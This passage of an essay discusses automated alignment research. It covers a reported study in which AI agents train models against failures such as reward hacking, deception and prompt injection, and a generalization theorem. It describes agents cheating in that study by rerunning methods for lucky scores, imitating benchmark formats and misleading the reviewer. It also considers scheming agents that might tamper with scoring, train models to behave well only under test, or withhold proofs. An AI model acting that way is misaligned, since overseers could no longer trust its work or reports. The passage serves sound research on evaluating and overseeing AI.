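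The best example is Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The study covered ten alignment failures, each paired with an open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could build on one another's code.

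Each score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark would score zero.

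| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalize | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data that the model processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
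| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

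For every failure, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

The researchers took several precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. A monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Agents also had to describe each method before they saw its result, and could not change the description afterwards.

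A later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. The only cheating attempt to reach the top three for its failure was a lucky rerun. Rechecking a Lean proof can't produce a luckier result, because the kernel returns the same answer every time.

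The check on the models' general abilities was weaker. It rejected a method only if a test showed a clear loss, so drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of the gains in safety may therefore have come with a real loss of usefulness.

The comparison with people was also uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures but could not test and revise them, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents mostly varied published methods (98% of their attempts on sycophancy used the same basic technique), so their main advantage was probably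 the number of attempts they could make.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in simulated audits covering all ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This setup is closer to how a company might use automated researchers, with one model helping to align its successor.

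Unlike theorems about idealized debaters or agents in small games, benchmarks test the network that people will use, which is an important advantage. But they cover only the failures somebody thought to test. An AI working on the problem has nothing to optimize if a failure is unknown, or too rare to appear in half an hour of training and a few hundred test questions.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, try to calculate how much such tests can show. They replace a single objective with a large collection of specific requirements. Each has its own measure of loss, its own kind of situation and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. For a driverless car, one requirement might concern ordinary steering and another the risk of collision in rare emergencies. The aim is to minimize

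P(average loss on a randomly chosen requirement > τ)

so that smoother steering cannot make up for more collisions.

Their simplest theorem gives the number of new requirements people would need to test to learn how much worse a system does on unseen requirements than on those used in training. To estimate the difference to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

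new requirements. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500, each tested on ten examples. Even this leaves a lot of room for failure, because the theorem measures the average squared excess over the threshold, with losses between 0 and 1. A system that exceeded every new threshold by 0.3 would raise this measure by only 0.09, which is within the margin of error. For ε = 0.01, people would need about 350,000 new requirements.

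The Anthropic study covered ten failures with one hidden benchmark each. The theorem also assumes that people draw the new requirements at random from a distribution that represents everything they want from the system, and nobody has such a distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the choice of requirements open. They treat mathematics as an exception because, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people asked for.

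Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of automated empirical research will make conceptual work easier to evaluate. Agents could, for example, run thousands of debates about questions with known answers to find out when judges go wrong. This would test some of the assumptions in the table's last column, including whether training finds the honest strategy. However, few disputed philosophical questions have known answers to compare with.

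The case for formal targets is stronger if the AIs doing the research might be scheming. Carlsmith points out that people could then no longer rely on the systems' past good behaviour and would have to judge the work itself. He considers it dangerous to use such systems at all, but is more optimistic about getting empirical or formally checkable work from them than conceptual work. The agents in Anthropic's study were not trying hard to avoid detection, but a scheming agent could tamper with the scoring or train a model to behave well only in situations that look like tests. Passing off a false Lean proof would be much harder if people wrote the statement and the agent could not alter it. The agent could still withhold a proof it had found, and no checker would reveal that.
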